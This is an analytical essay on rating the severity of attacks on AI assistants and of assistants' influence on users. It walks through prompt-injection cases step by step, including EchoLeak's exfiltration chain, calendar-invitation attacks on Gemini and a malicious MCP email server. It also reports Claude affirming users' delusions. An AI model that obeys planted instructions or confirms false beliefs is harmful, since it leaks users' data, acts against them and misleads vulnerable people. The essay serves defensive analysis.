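This is reasonable when the words harm nobody, such as when someone gets a chatbot to be rude to them, but less so when somebody else will act on the words. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google also declined to fix a flaw that lets an attacker put invisible text in an email for Gemini to read, because it considers this social engineering. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* says the same technique could replace the organiser's details in a calendar invitation. Google is right that the victim still has to believe the message, but the attacker can rely on the victim's trust in Gemini instead of having to earn it.

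Some defenders of low ratings make an exception for assistants whose only product is text. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that the real flaw is usually in the application around the model. He makes an exception for an assistant that reads security logs and raises alerts, where an attacker can write instructions into the logs. Trail of Bits describes a similar attack, in which the model filters out critical warnings before staff see them. A break-in could then go unnoticed even though the assistant takes no forbidden action and leaks nothing.

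### What the user agreed to

In February 2026, Anthropic declined to fix a flaw in extensions for its Claude Desktop app. These extensions are MCP servers that run on the user's computer with the user's full privileges. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a researcher asked Claude to check his latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude followed them using another extension that can execute commands.

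Anthropic replied that the reported flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model", since users choose which servers to install and what those servers may do. *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that a spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without asking for permission.

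That is a good argument when the installed program is itself the attacker. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious server on the user's computer can already run any code because the user started it, so a hidden sentence in its description adds little. The argument also weakens Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments, because their malicious servers ran locally. In a real attack, such a server could probably have read the secret file without the model's help. They note that a remote server would send the same text, but they didn't test one.

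The argument fails when the server is remote. The flight-search firm runs its program on its own computers and can't see anything in the user's mailbox unless the assistant passes it on. The poisoned description then gives the firm access that installation did not.

It also fails in LayerX's case, because neither extension was malicious. The user had agreed to let Claude run commands, but not to let anyone who could add a calendar event choose those commands.

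A rug pull can also make consent out of date. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 Elastic Security Labs finding that most MCP clients don't ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. A user who approved the original description hasn't meaningfully agreed to the new one.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

OpenAI (2026) started a bug bounty programme in March for safety problems that may not count as security flaws. It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A model can respond differently to the same text, so reviewers need some threshold to rule out flukes. But 50% is much higher than they need for this, since an attack that works in 10 out of 100 trials is not a fluke.

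A low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The chance passes 50% at 35 tries.

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
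|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The lowest rate in the table is the one Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Claude Fable 5, the most resistant model in their study.

However, the tries may not be independent. Suppose an attack has a 2% average success rate because it always works against 2% of assistants and never against the rest. Sending it 100 times to the same assistant would have a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, not 87%. Real attacks seem to fall between these extremes. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, 93.5% of the combinations of model, framework and attack gave the same result both times. If each result had been independent, with the overall success rate of 22.9%, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time. Whether an attack works therefore depends mostly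 on the combination and only partly on chance.

An attacker can get around this by changing the wording between tries, as the human testers with success rates near 100% did. The attacker can also try many people once each. If someone emails 10,000 users of the travel assistant and the average success rate is 2%, the expected number of victims is 200. This is true even if the attempts aren't independent, although the actual number could vary much more if all the users have the same assistant.

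A low success rate is more reassuring when failed attempts can expose the attack. If the assistant warns its user after each failure, or the operator blocks the sender, the attacker may get only a few tries. A report should therefore give both the success rate and the number of tries an attacker could make before someone noticed.

### Whose job it is to fix the problem

According to the bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft have all said that MCP's ability to run commands on a user's computer is intentional. A common standard has to suit many kinds of software, so its designers avoid restricting what developers can run. LangChain holds application developers responsible for checking inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's rejection of their reports as leaving that job to model developers, so there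 is no agreement on who is responsible.

There are good reasons for a framework to pass text along unchecked. It can't easily determine whether a supplier has a legitimate reason to mention another tool, and simple scanners miss many attacks while flagging some harmless descriptions. The maintainers of MCP's development kit also made a reasonable point about rug pulls, because a dishonest server wouldn't send a notice that its tools had changed.

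But the maintainers' alternative, having the application review tool calls, works only if the application does so and shows the user enough to judge them. Many approval windows show too little. Pinning would be a better defense against rug pulls because the client can detect the change without notice from the server.

The MCP specification has a binding rule about the labels on tools, though not about their descriptions. Mohiuddin therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that it contains no binding security requirements, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes internet standards. As bdtechtalks argues, leaving security to tens of thousands of developers guarantees mistakes, because many aren't security specialists.

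Finding out who will accept a report can also be hard. In July 2025, the security company Tenable tried to tell GitHub that a file's name could inject instructions into its Copilot Chat assistant. GitHub insisted on a reporting service that Tenable said it couldn't use. Microsoft opened a case four weeks after Tenable's first message, once Tenable had noticed that the project's instructions now directed reports to Microsoft. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says the vendor then decided that this wasn't a security issue because its Workspace Trust feature, which asks users whether they trust a project's folder, should prevent the attack. That protection depends on users understanding that trusting a folder means trusting the names of the files in it.

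The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) argues that a fix at any single point would not be enough, and recommends reworking everything from the protocol's design to long-term monitoring. That may be right, but it doesn't help a security team decide who should handle a particular report. "Another layer is responsible" is a fair reply when that layer has a working safeguard and its owner accepts the job. Otherwise, the report should also go to a second recipient.

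### Known limits of language models

According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed four reports about its Copilot assistant from cybersecurity engineer John Russell, saying that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell had got Copilot to reveal its standing instructions, bypassed a restriction on file uploads and run commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. TecnetOne says the debate that followed was about whether these were threats or known limitations of language models.

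Some vendors publish such exclusions in advance. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer no reward for problems the company already knows about. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses inherent in the underlying AI model, even though it lists rug pulls and tool shadowing among the risks to users. Vault stores passwords and keys, so its customers may have a lot to lose from those weaknesses.

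If prompt injection has no complete fix, a developer who has already seen many successful attacks learns little from another one. The security blogger mbgsec (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, questions whether vendors should ask researchers to report every success privately. Private reporting is meant to give a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, so it makes less sense when no fix is coming.

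But being well known doesn't make a weakness less severe. George Chalhoub, of University College London, told Fortune (2025) that the risk is severe because prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and ...". Companies can also block particular ways of exploiting a weakness they can't remove. About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched Copilot against another attack, in which a single click let an attacker's server keep extracting the victim's personal information even after the victim closed Copilot.

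Microsoft also based its rating of a flaw found by Zenity Labs on what an attacker could take, not on whether it could fix the cause. Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Microsoft's tools, and emailed it planted instructions, which worked without anyone clicking anything. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) recounts that the agent replied with customer records. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months, according to Zenity's account, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised Zenity's particular prompts, so the general weakness probably remained.

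### The missing victim

Vendors also point out when nobody is known to have been harmed by a flaw, as Google did with false warnings in Gemini's email summaries. This is evidence about how likely harm is, not how severe it would be. It is still useful to a team that can't fix everything at once, because it makes sense to start with the flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

Vendors don't always require a victim. For its Copilot bounty programme, Microsoft asks for flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its customers' security, and a demonstration can meet that standard. Zenity attacked its own copy of the agent, so no real customer lost data, but the flaw still got the top rating. For harmful actions that its bounty programme doesn't list by name, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm". This seems a better test than requiring a victim, because it excludes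 far-fetched scenarios without waiting for someone to get hurt.

The absence of known victims is least reassuring when victims wouldn't notice the harm. Microsoft discovered by searching for links that companies were trying to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. A user who received a biased recommendation would have had little reason to complain. A stolen password or an unexpected charge is more likely to be noticed, so a long period without reports is more reassuring for those harms.

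### Ratings that are too high

Security companies have the opposite incentive to vendors, since an alarming report can bring publicity and customers. Office 365 for IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, although it found Zenity's sobering. Academic work can also involve commercial interests. Shaikh and Montaruli, who recommend monitoring assistants while they run, work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software.

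LayerX's report on Claude Desktop is an example of a questionable score. LayerX wrote that the flaw "earned" a CVSS score of 10 out of 10, but its researcher Roy Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself. LayerX also claims that the attack needs no user interaction, but the user had to install an extension that runs commands, allow it to act without asking, and then give Claude a vague request about the calendar.

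Under CVSS 3.0, correcting a score of 10 lowers it to 9.6 if the rater decides that the attack needs the user to take part. If the rater also treats the attack as complex, because it depends on an unusual combination of tools, the score falls to 8.3, which is High rather than Critical. Neither correction accounts for how many people have that combination. LayerX counts more than 10,000 users across 50 extensions but doesn't report how many had connected both a calendar and a tool that runs commands, so the attack could devastate a few people and not affect the rest.

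Much research on tool poisoning also starts with the malicious tool already installed. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it doesn't measure how often people install such tools. The headline "22.9% of attacks succeed" for Shaikh and Montaruli's study would leave out that the tool was already installed and that few of those successes were confirmed thefts.

Researchers who set their own scale can rate severity very differently from vendors. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 MCP servers on the public internet, gives tool poisoning its top rating of Critical on affected servers, the same rating it gives flaws that let an attacker run commands. The audit and the vendors could both be right, because the audit ranked risks on exposed servers while LangChain and deepset were judging their own libraries, a difference the label "Critical" doesn't show.

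There is also little sign that vendors and maintainers play down flaws in MCP software generally. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) searched CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and confirmed 24 entries that concerned the protocol. Most were rated Critical or High, and most were ordinary coding errors that developers know how to fix, such as letting an attacker run commands or read files outside a permitted folder. However, the catalogue is a poor guide to how vendors treat manipulation, because a report that a vendor rejects may never get an entry.

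Rating every injection high would also make the ratings useless. Suppose the travel company receives 40 reports in a month. In 38 of them, someone got the assistant to praise a rival airline, and in the other two, a stranger's email can make it charge the customer's card. If all 40 are Critical, the team has no reason to start with the two that matter and may learn to ignore the word. To avoid this, the team could follow Thacker's recommendation to change the application where possible instead of adding rules to the model's instructions one by one, because attackers can usually get around such rules. It could then file the 38 reports as examples of one known weakness and treat the assistant's unsupervised access to the card as the flaw to fix.

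A company may still act on a report that it gives a low security rating. Cursor acknowledged a report that its assistant could confuse one tool with another, but classed the problem as a functional issue, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025). Developers fix functional issues too, though usually without a deadline or a public warning. That is acceptable for minor errors, such as picking the wrong clock, but not when an assistant sends a customer's passport number to the wrong firm.

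## When a technical flaw becomes serious

The damage a planted sentence can do is limited by what the assistant reading it can do. Suppose the travel company starts with a very limited assistant that reads public web pages about hotels and answers questions. It can't see the customer's email or make bookings, and it retains nothing between conversations. A hotel hides an instruction on its web page telling assistants to recommend that hotel. The customer may end up in a mediocre hotel, but the attack changes only the assistant's words, so Microsoft's classification gives the attack no clear severity rating.

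### Six changes to one assistant

The company now adds features one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The ratings below apply Microsoft's published rules to an invented product, so they are estimates.

*The assistant gains private data.* The company connects the assistant to the customer's mailbox, which contains a passport number. A planted instruction can make the assistant look up the number, but the assistant can put it only in its reply, which only the customer reads. The attacker gains little except material for a more convincing lie, such as a false warning that quotes a real booking. The severity rating is still unclear, but anyone who knows the customer's email address can now get text to the assistant by sending an email.

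*The flaw gains a way to send data out.* Once the app starts to show links, the assistant can write one whose address contains the passport number, and the attacker's server receives the number when the customer clicks. Microsoft rates this kind of theft Important.

The rating rises to Critical when the app starts to load pictures in replies automatically, because the user no longer has to click anything for data to leak. If the passport number is in a picture's address, the app sends it to the attacker as soon as the reply appears.

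*The planted text persists.* The company gives the assistant a memory. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may leak the details of every later trip, even after the customer deletes the email. The rating stays at Critical, the highest level.

*Many users share the tool.* An instruction in the flight-search tool's description reaches every customer of every company that connects the tool, while an email reaches only one mailbox. The rating again stays at Critical because the number of victims isn't a factor in Microsoft's rules for prompt injection.

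*One agent's output feeds another.* The company splits the assistant into two agents. The research agent reads web pages and has no access to anything private, while the booking agent holds the customer's card and acts on the research agent's notes. A rater who looked only at the research agent would find nothing with a clear rating. But if that agent copies a planted instruction into its notes, the booking agent may follow it and spend the customer's money. If nobody has to approve the purchase, the flaw is Critical.

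Persistence and sharing can multiply the loss from a flaw without changing its rating. A team with ten Critical flaws could use these two factors to decide which to fix first.

Each condition has a safeguard that removes or weakens it. The last column of the table is a judgement about what customers would notice, not a measurement.

| Condition | Safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Share one chosen email at a time | The customer has to find the right email |
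| A way out | Allow links and messages only to a fixed list of addresses | The assistant can't link to a small hotel's own site |
| No click | Ask before every purchase, message or outside request | The assistant can't work while the customer is asleep |
| Persistence | Block saving to memory after the assistant reads outside text | The customer has to repeat some preferences |
| Sharing | Review each tool and fix its version | Improvements and repairs arrive later |
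| Linked agents | Pass only set fields between agents, such as price and date | The booking agent never learns that the hotel's lift is broken |

The third safeguard, asking for approval, lowers a flaw's rating from Critical to Important, but the customer's risk may fall by less. Human reviewers in Anthropic's test let most dangerous commands through, so most of the expected loss could remain.

### The lethal trifecta

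Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the most dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data from an assistant that has all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data out.

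Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, but this can be difficult because a single tool can supply several. A mailbox contains private data and lets strangers write to the assistant. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public messages from anyone, read private code and publish the result.

Willison also blames the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to mix tools from different suppliers. A user could combine a mailbox from one supplier with a web browser from another, and neither supplier would have designed or tested that combination. He lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers have found this weakness since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But no vendor can do that for tools that users combine themselves.

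The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker could still trick an assistant with no private data into buying the wrong ticket or cancelling a valid one. Willison acknowledged this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. An agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

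- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, for example by making a booking or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't act on its own, and a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does.

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant. It reads the web [A] and uses private information to make bookings [B], so Meta restricts [C]. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. The second restriction would stop the trick with the picture, because that trick requires the assistant to construct an address containing the passport number.

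An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. The travel assistant could search the web freely while it has no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to the mailbox. The order matters because an instruction planted in a web page would still be in the conversation when the assistant gained that access.

The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison describes a study by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. If ordinary software restricts a tool to sending messages only to approved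 addresses, clever wording can't get around the restriction.

Meta says its rule reduces severity "deterministically". That is a fair description of such a list but not of a confirmation window, because a user may blindly confirm a warning, an example Meta gives.

It also states that the rule doesn't cover lower-consequence results, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. An assistant that can read the web and the mailbox but can't act satisfies the rule. It can still tell its user to call a criminal about a stolen password, which for some users would be worse than losing a few emails.

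Memory creates another gap, because the Rule of Two counts properties within one session. Suppose the assistant reads a hotel's page on Monday and saves a planted instruction. On Tuesday it reads no outside text, so it appears to lack property [A] and is allowed to use the mailbox and make bookings. To close the gap, the operator would have to treat anything the assistant saved on Monday as untrustworthy too. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two accounts for how many people use a tool, so although they help a designer avoid the worst combinations, a security team can't use them to decide which of two bad ones to fix first.

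### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both companies made it public in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past one defence after another.

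1. The attacker sent an email that looked like an ordinary business request to its reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection didn't recognise it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the planted instruction.
3. Copilot put sensitive information into the address of a link in its reply. Another filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them.
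4. At this point, the employee still had to click. The researchers replaced the link with a picture that loads automatically, and the app blocked it because the address wasn't on its approved list.
5. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list and would fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers sent the picture request through it, and the information reached their server.

This resembles the first three changes to the travel assistant, and it shows how much work can go into removing one click. It also shows that a fixed list of addresses is only as safe as the least safe service on it. A co-founder of Aim told Fortune that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points but failed because AI is so unpredictable and there is so much to defend.

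The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did nothing unusual, but it would have failed if they had never asked Copilot anything.

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, has two official severity scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High). According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, both ratings describe an attack that is easy, works over the internet, needs no account or user action, and can expose a great deal of information. They differ in that only Microsoft's includes damage beyond the component that has the flaw and the attacker's ability to alter some information.

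Under the CVSS formula, changing only the first of these judgements would raise the US score to 8.6, and changing only the second would raise it to 8.2, so the flaw becomes Critical only if both change. A team that deals with Critical flaws first might treat EchoLeak as an emergency or leave it for next week, depending on which score it read, even though nobody disagreed about how the attack works. The click affects the rating too. If the researchers had stopped at step 3, Microsoft's other judgements would have given a score of 8.2, which is High.

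Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, and that the default settings left most organisations exposed. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. But Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. EchoLeak confirms that a widely used product can combine access to private data, a way to send that data out, and no need for the user to click anything, though the only reported theft was in researchers' tests.

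Willison's list of similar findings goes back to 2023, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system. Aim Labs claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could steal only limited kinds of data.

Organisations can stop Copilot from reading email sent by outsiders, so that an attacker's message can't reach it. But this makes Copilot much less useful to anyone who deals with the public. A travel agent who asks for a summary of the morning's messages mostly wants to know what customers wrote, and the summary would leave those messages out because customers are outsiders.

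Blocking the route by which data leaves is easier but hard to verify. Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from the computers running the agent, not the user's own, so an employer monitoring its network might not have seen the leak.

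### Invitations that open windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 threats to people who use Google's Gemini assistants. In most of the demonstrations, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The attack begins when the user asks about the week's events and the assistant reads the title. Using only their own accounts, the researchers made the assistant delete appointments, stream video of the user, reveal the subject of an email, and turn on a boiler.

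The method scores each threat for impact and likelihood. The impact score is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, each on a scale from negligible to critical. A financial loss is minor below $100 and critical above $10,000. For safety, showing the user false information is minor and a threat to life is critical. The scale therefore covers harm to a person, which the damage scales in DREAD and CVSS mostly leave out.

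Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. The table gives the scores for a typical attack, before and after the researchers' proposed safeguards.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant works inside) |
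| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5, very likely | 1.17, unlikely |

A grid then combines the two scores into a level of risk. Before any safeguards, the researchers rated four threats Critical: streaming video, opening the windows of the user's home, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads by emailing the victim's contacts. They rated two more Very High and four High. That puts 10 of the 14 threats, or 71%, at High or above, although the paper gives the share as 73%. The 73% would fit if they counted video streaming twice, since they delivered that attack both by invitation and by email.

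Some of the ratings are less solid than others. Nassi and colleagues describe the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft, and for disinformation they rely on another researcher's demonstration. They also give disinformation the lowest rating, Low, but in the text they call its impact minor, which should make it Medium on their own grid.

The label "very likely" is also misleading, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often the model follows the attacker's instructions or how many people would want to try. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the same work, points out that the planted text takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it again, which isn't guaranteed.

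This method and Microsoft's treat clicks very differently. An attack that needs no action from the user would score 3 instead of 2 on the last factor, raising the average from 2.5 to 2.67. Both averages count as very likely, so the risk would stay the same. Nassi and colleagues argue that people check their calendars and email several times a day, so an attack that waits for a request is nearly as effective as one that needs none. That is convincing for common requests, but less so for a click on a strange link, which many users would refuse.

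The attack on the home is the clearest evidence that linking agents is dangerous. In Gemini, a main model assigned work to one agent for the calendar and another for household devices. Google had allowed only the main model to start an agent, and kept each agent's working text private. But the calendar agent still had to report its findings to the main model, and its report contained the planted title. When the user later wrote an ordinary reply such as "thanks", the main model instructed the household agent to open the windows. Keeping agents apart therefore achieves little if one can pass on free text that another will obey.

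Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google says it responded by asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and improving its detection of planted instructions. Confirmation is a minor inconvenience before the assistant opens a window, but it would become tiresome if the assistant also asked every time someone wanted the lights on after checking their calendar.

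The researchers then rated the threats again after estimating the effect of five safeguards they had chosen, some of which resemble Google's. Six threats were now rated Medium, four Low and four Very Low. These ratings are estimates and don't come from testing Google's fixes. Google tested its defences internally by rerunning the original attacks and variations on them, and reported that they held.

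The new ratings also depend on a small margin. The safeguards lower only the likelihood, and the new average of 1.17 is just below 1.2, where the "unlikely" band ends. One extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, which counts as moderately likely, and streaming video or stealing emails would go back to High. There is reason to add that point, because an attacker may not need a cluster of processors or a doctorate. The study of 12 defences that Willison describes included a competition in which 500 people together defeated all 12.

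Some of the evidence that planted text persists also comes from the laboratory. Microsoft found companies trying to plant text in real users' assistants, but the results are unknown. Nassi and colleagues' evidence that a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another comes entirely from their own accounts.

### A malicious email tool

In September 2025, a real attack was carried out through postmark-mcp, an MCP server named after Postmark, a service that businesses use to send email. Someone unconnected with Postmark had published the server on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

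The model didn't cause the leak. It called the tool to send an email, and the tool added a recipient that never appeared in the model's input. Scanning the tool's description would have found nothing wrong, and a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have leaked just as much. Letting the assistant read only trusted messages, one way to satisfy the Rule of Two, wouldn't have helped either, because the tool itself was malicious.

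The case confirms the danger of a shared tool that people have stopped checking. One change reached everyone who installed the new version, and once the tool was in use, they didn't have to click anything for it to work. A developer who installed the server in September would keep leaking email until they removed it.

The number of people affected is much less clear. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that comes to 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, calls this a "guestimate".

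ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that is right, the package can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long. A total for the whole package would also include the harmless versions, and one developer can download the same package many times, so the number of organisations that lost email could be far below 300. The existence of the malicious code is well established, but the size of the theft is uncertain because neither Koi nor ThaiCERT names a victim.

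An operator could have avoided the attack by staying on a version it had reviewed and reading the changes before updating. Someone who reads the changes can easily spot one added line, but few small companies have a person to read every update to every tool. Restricting which addresses the server could contact might not have worked, because the hidden copy could go through the same email service as the legitimate message.

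Logs offer a better chance of discovery afterwards because they show everyone who received each email, including recipients the assistant didn't intend. Postmark, which told The Stack that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package", advised users to check their logs. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but that didn't remove it from the computers where developers had already installed it.

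## When influence on users becomes serious

When an assistant sways its own user, the damage depends more on who the user is and what they are about to decide than on what the assistant can access, which mainly determines how much damage a technical flaw can do.

An assistant that tends to agree with people might tell a user, "You're right, trust yourself." If the user is choosing a kitchen colour, at worst they waste a tin of paint. The same reply can cause serious harm under five conditions.

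- *The person is vulnerable.* The user hasn't slept for days and thinks the neighbours are watching him. Agreement may strengthen a delusion.
- *The exposure is long or repeated.* He gets the same answer every night for three months. Each conversation could renew an effect that would otherwise fade.
- *The decision can't be undone.* He asks about stopping a medicine, and by the time he regrets it, it may be too late.
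- *He relies on one assistant.* Nobody else hears about the plan, so nobody objects to it.
- *The assistant has very many users.* This doesn't make any single case worse. But if an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day, something that goes wrong once in a million conversations happens 100 times a day.

The evidence about these conditions includes large counts of vulnerable users and heavy reliance, but the evidence on irreversible decisions comes mainly from lawsuits that no court has yet decided.

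### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the medicines, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

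A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Distortion of beliefs is mild if the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. Distortion of actions is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates.

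| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates differ widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development, which accounts for about 40% of use.

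In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude typically agreed with what the user already suspected and rarely invented claims outright. It answered claims of surveillance or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then built on the answer. In the cases involving actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged.

Anthropic stresses that these users were not "passively manipulated", because they asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely pushed back. An assistant that confirms a delusion still misrepresents the facts, which could count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. It probably wouldn't under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. Someone who asks for a break-up message and gets one hasn't obviously been manipulated under either definition, so the study covers more than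 manipulation.

### Who was most at risk, and what they thought of it

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection" (such as treating it as a master or a god) in 1 in 3,900.

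As each factor became more severe, disempowerment potential generally became more common. So did signs that the potential had turned into actual harm, with the strongest links for attachment and authority projection. This fits the idea that vulnerable or dependent people are easier to lead, but part of the link may come from the method. The same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, and the categories overlap. For example, a user who writes "You know better than me" (authority projection) could easily also write "I only trust your ethical guidance" (severely distorted value judgement).

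In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about actions people regretted, such as messaging an ex-partner, but miss the false beliefs. GPT-4o's flattery similarly did not show up in OpenAI's user ratings.

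Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. When they chose the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering answers changed little. This result is more reassuring than the users' ratings, but it also means that training with such a model probably wouldn't remove the problem.

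Among rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

### What a transcript can't show

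A model often can't determine from a transcript whether a user's belief is false. Some people who say that a former partner is stalking them, or that their current partner is manipulative, are right. The model also can't determine what the user would have done without the assistant. Someone who sends an angry message that Claude drafted might otherwise have written a worse one.

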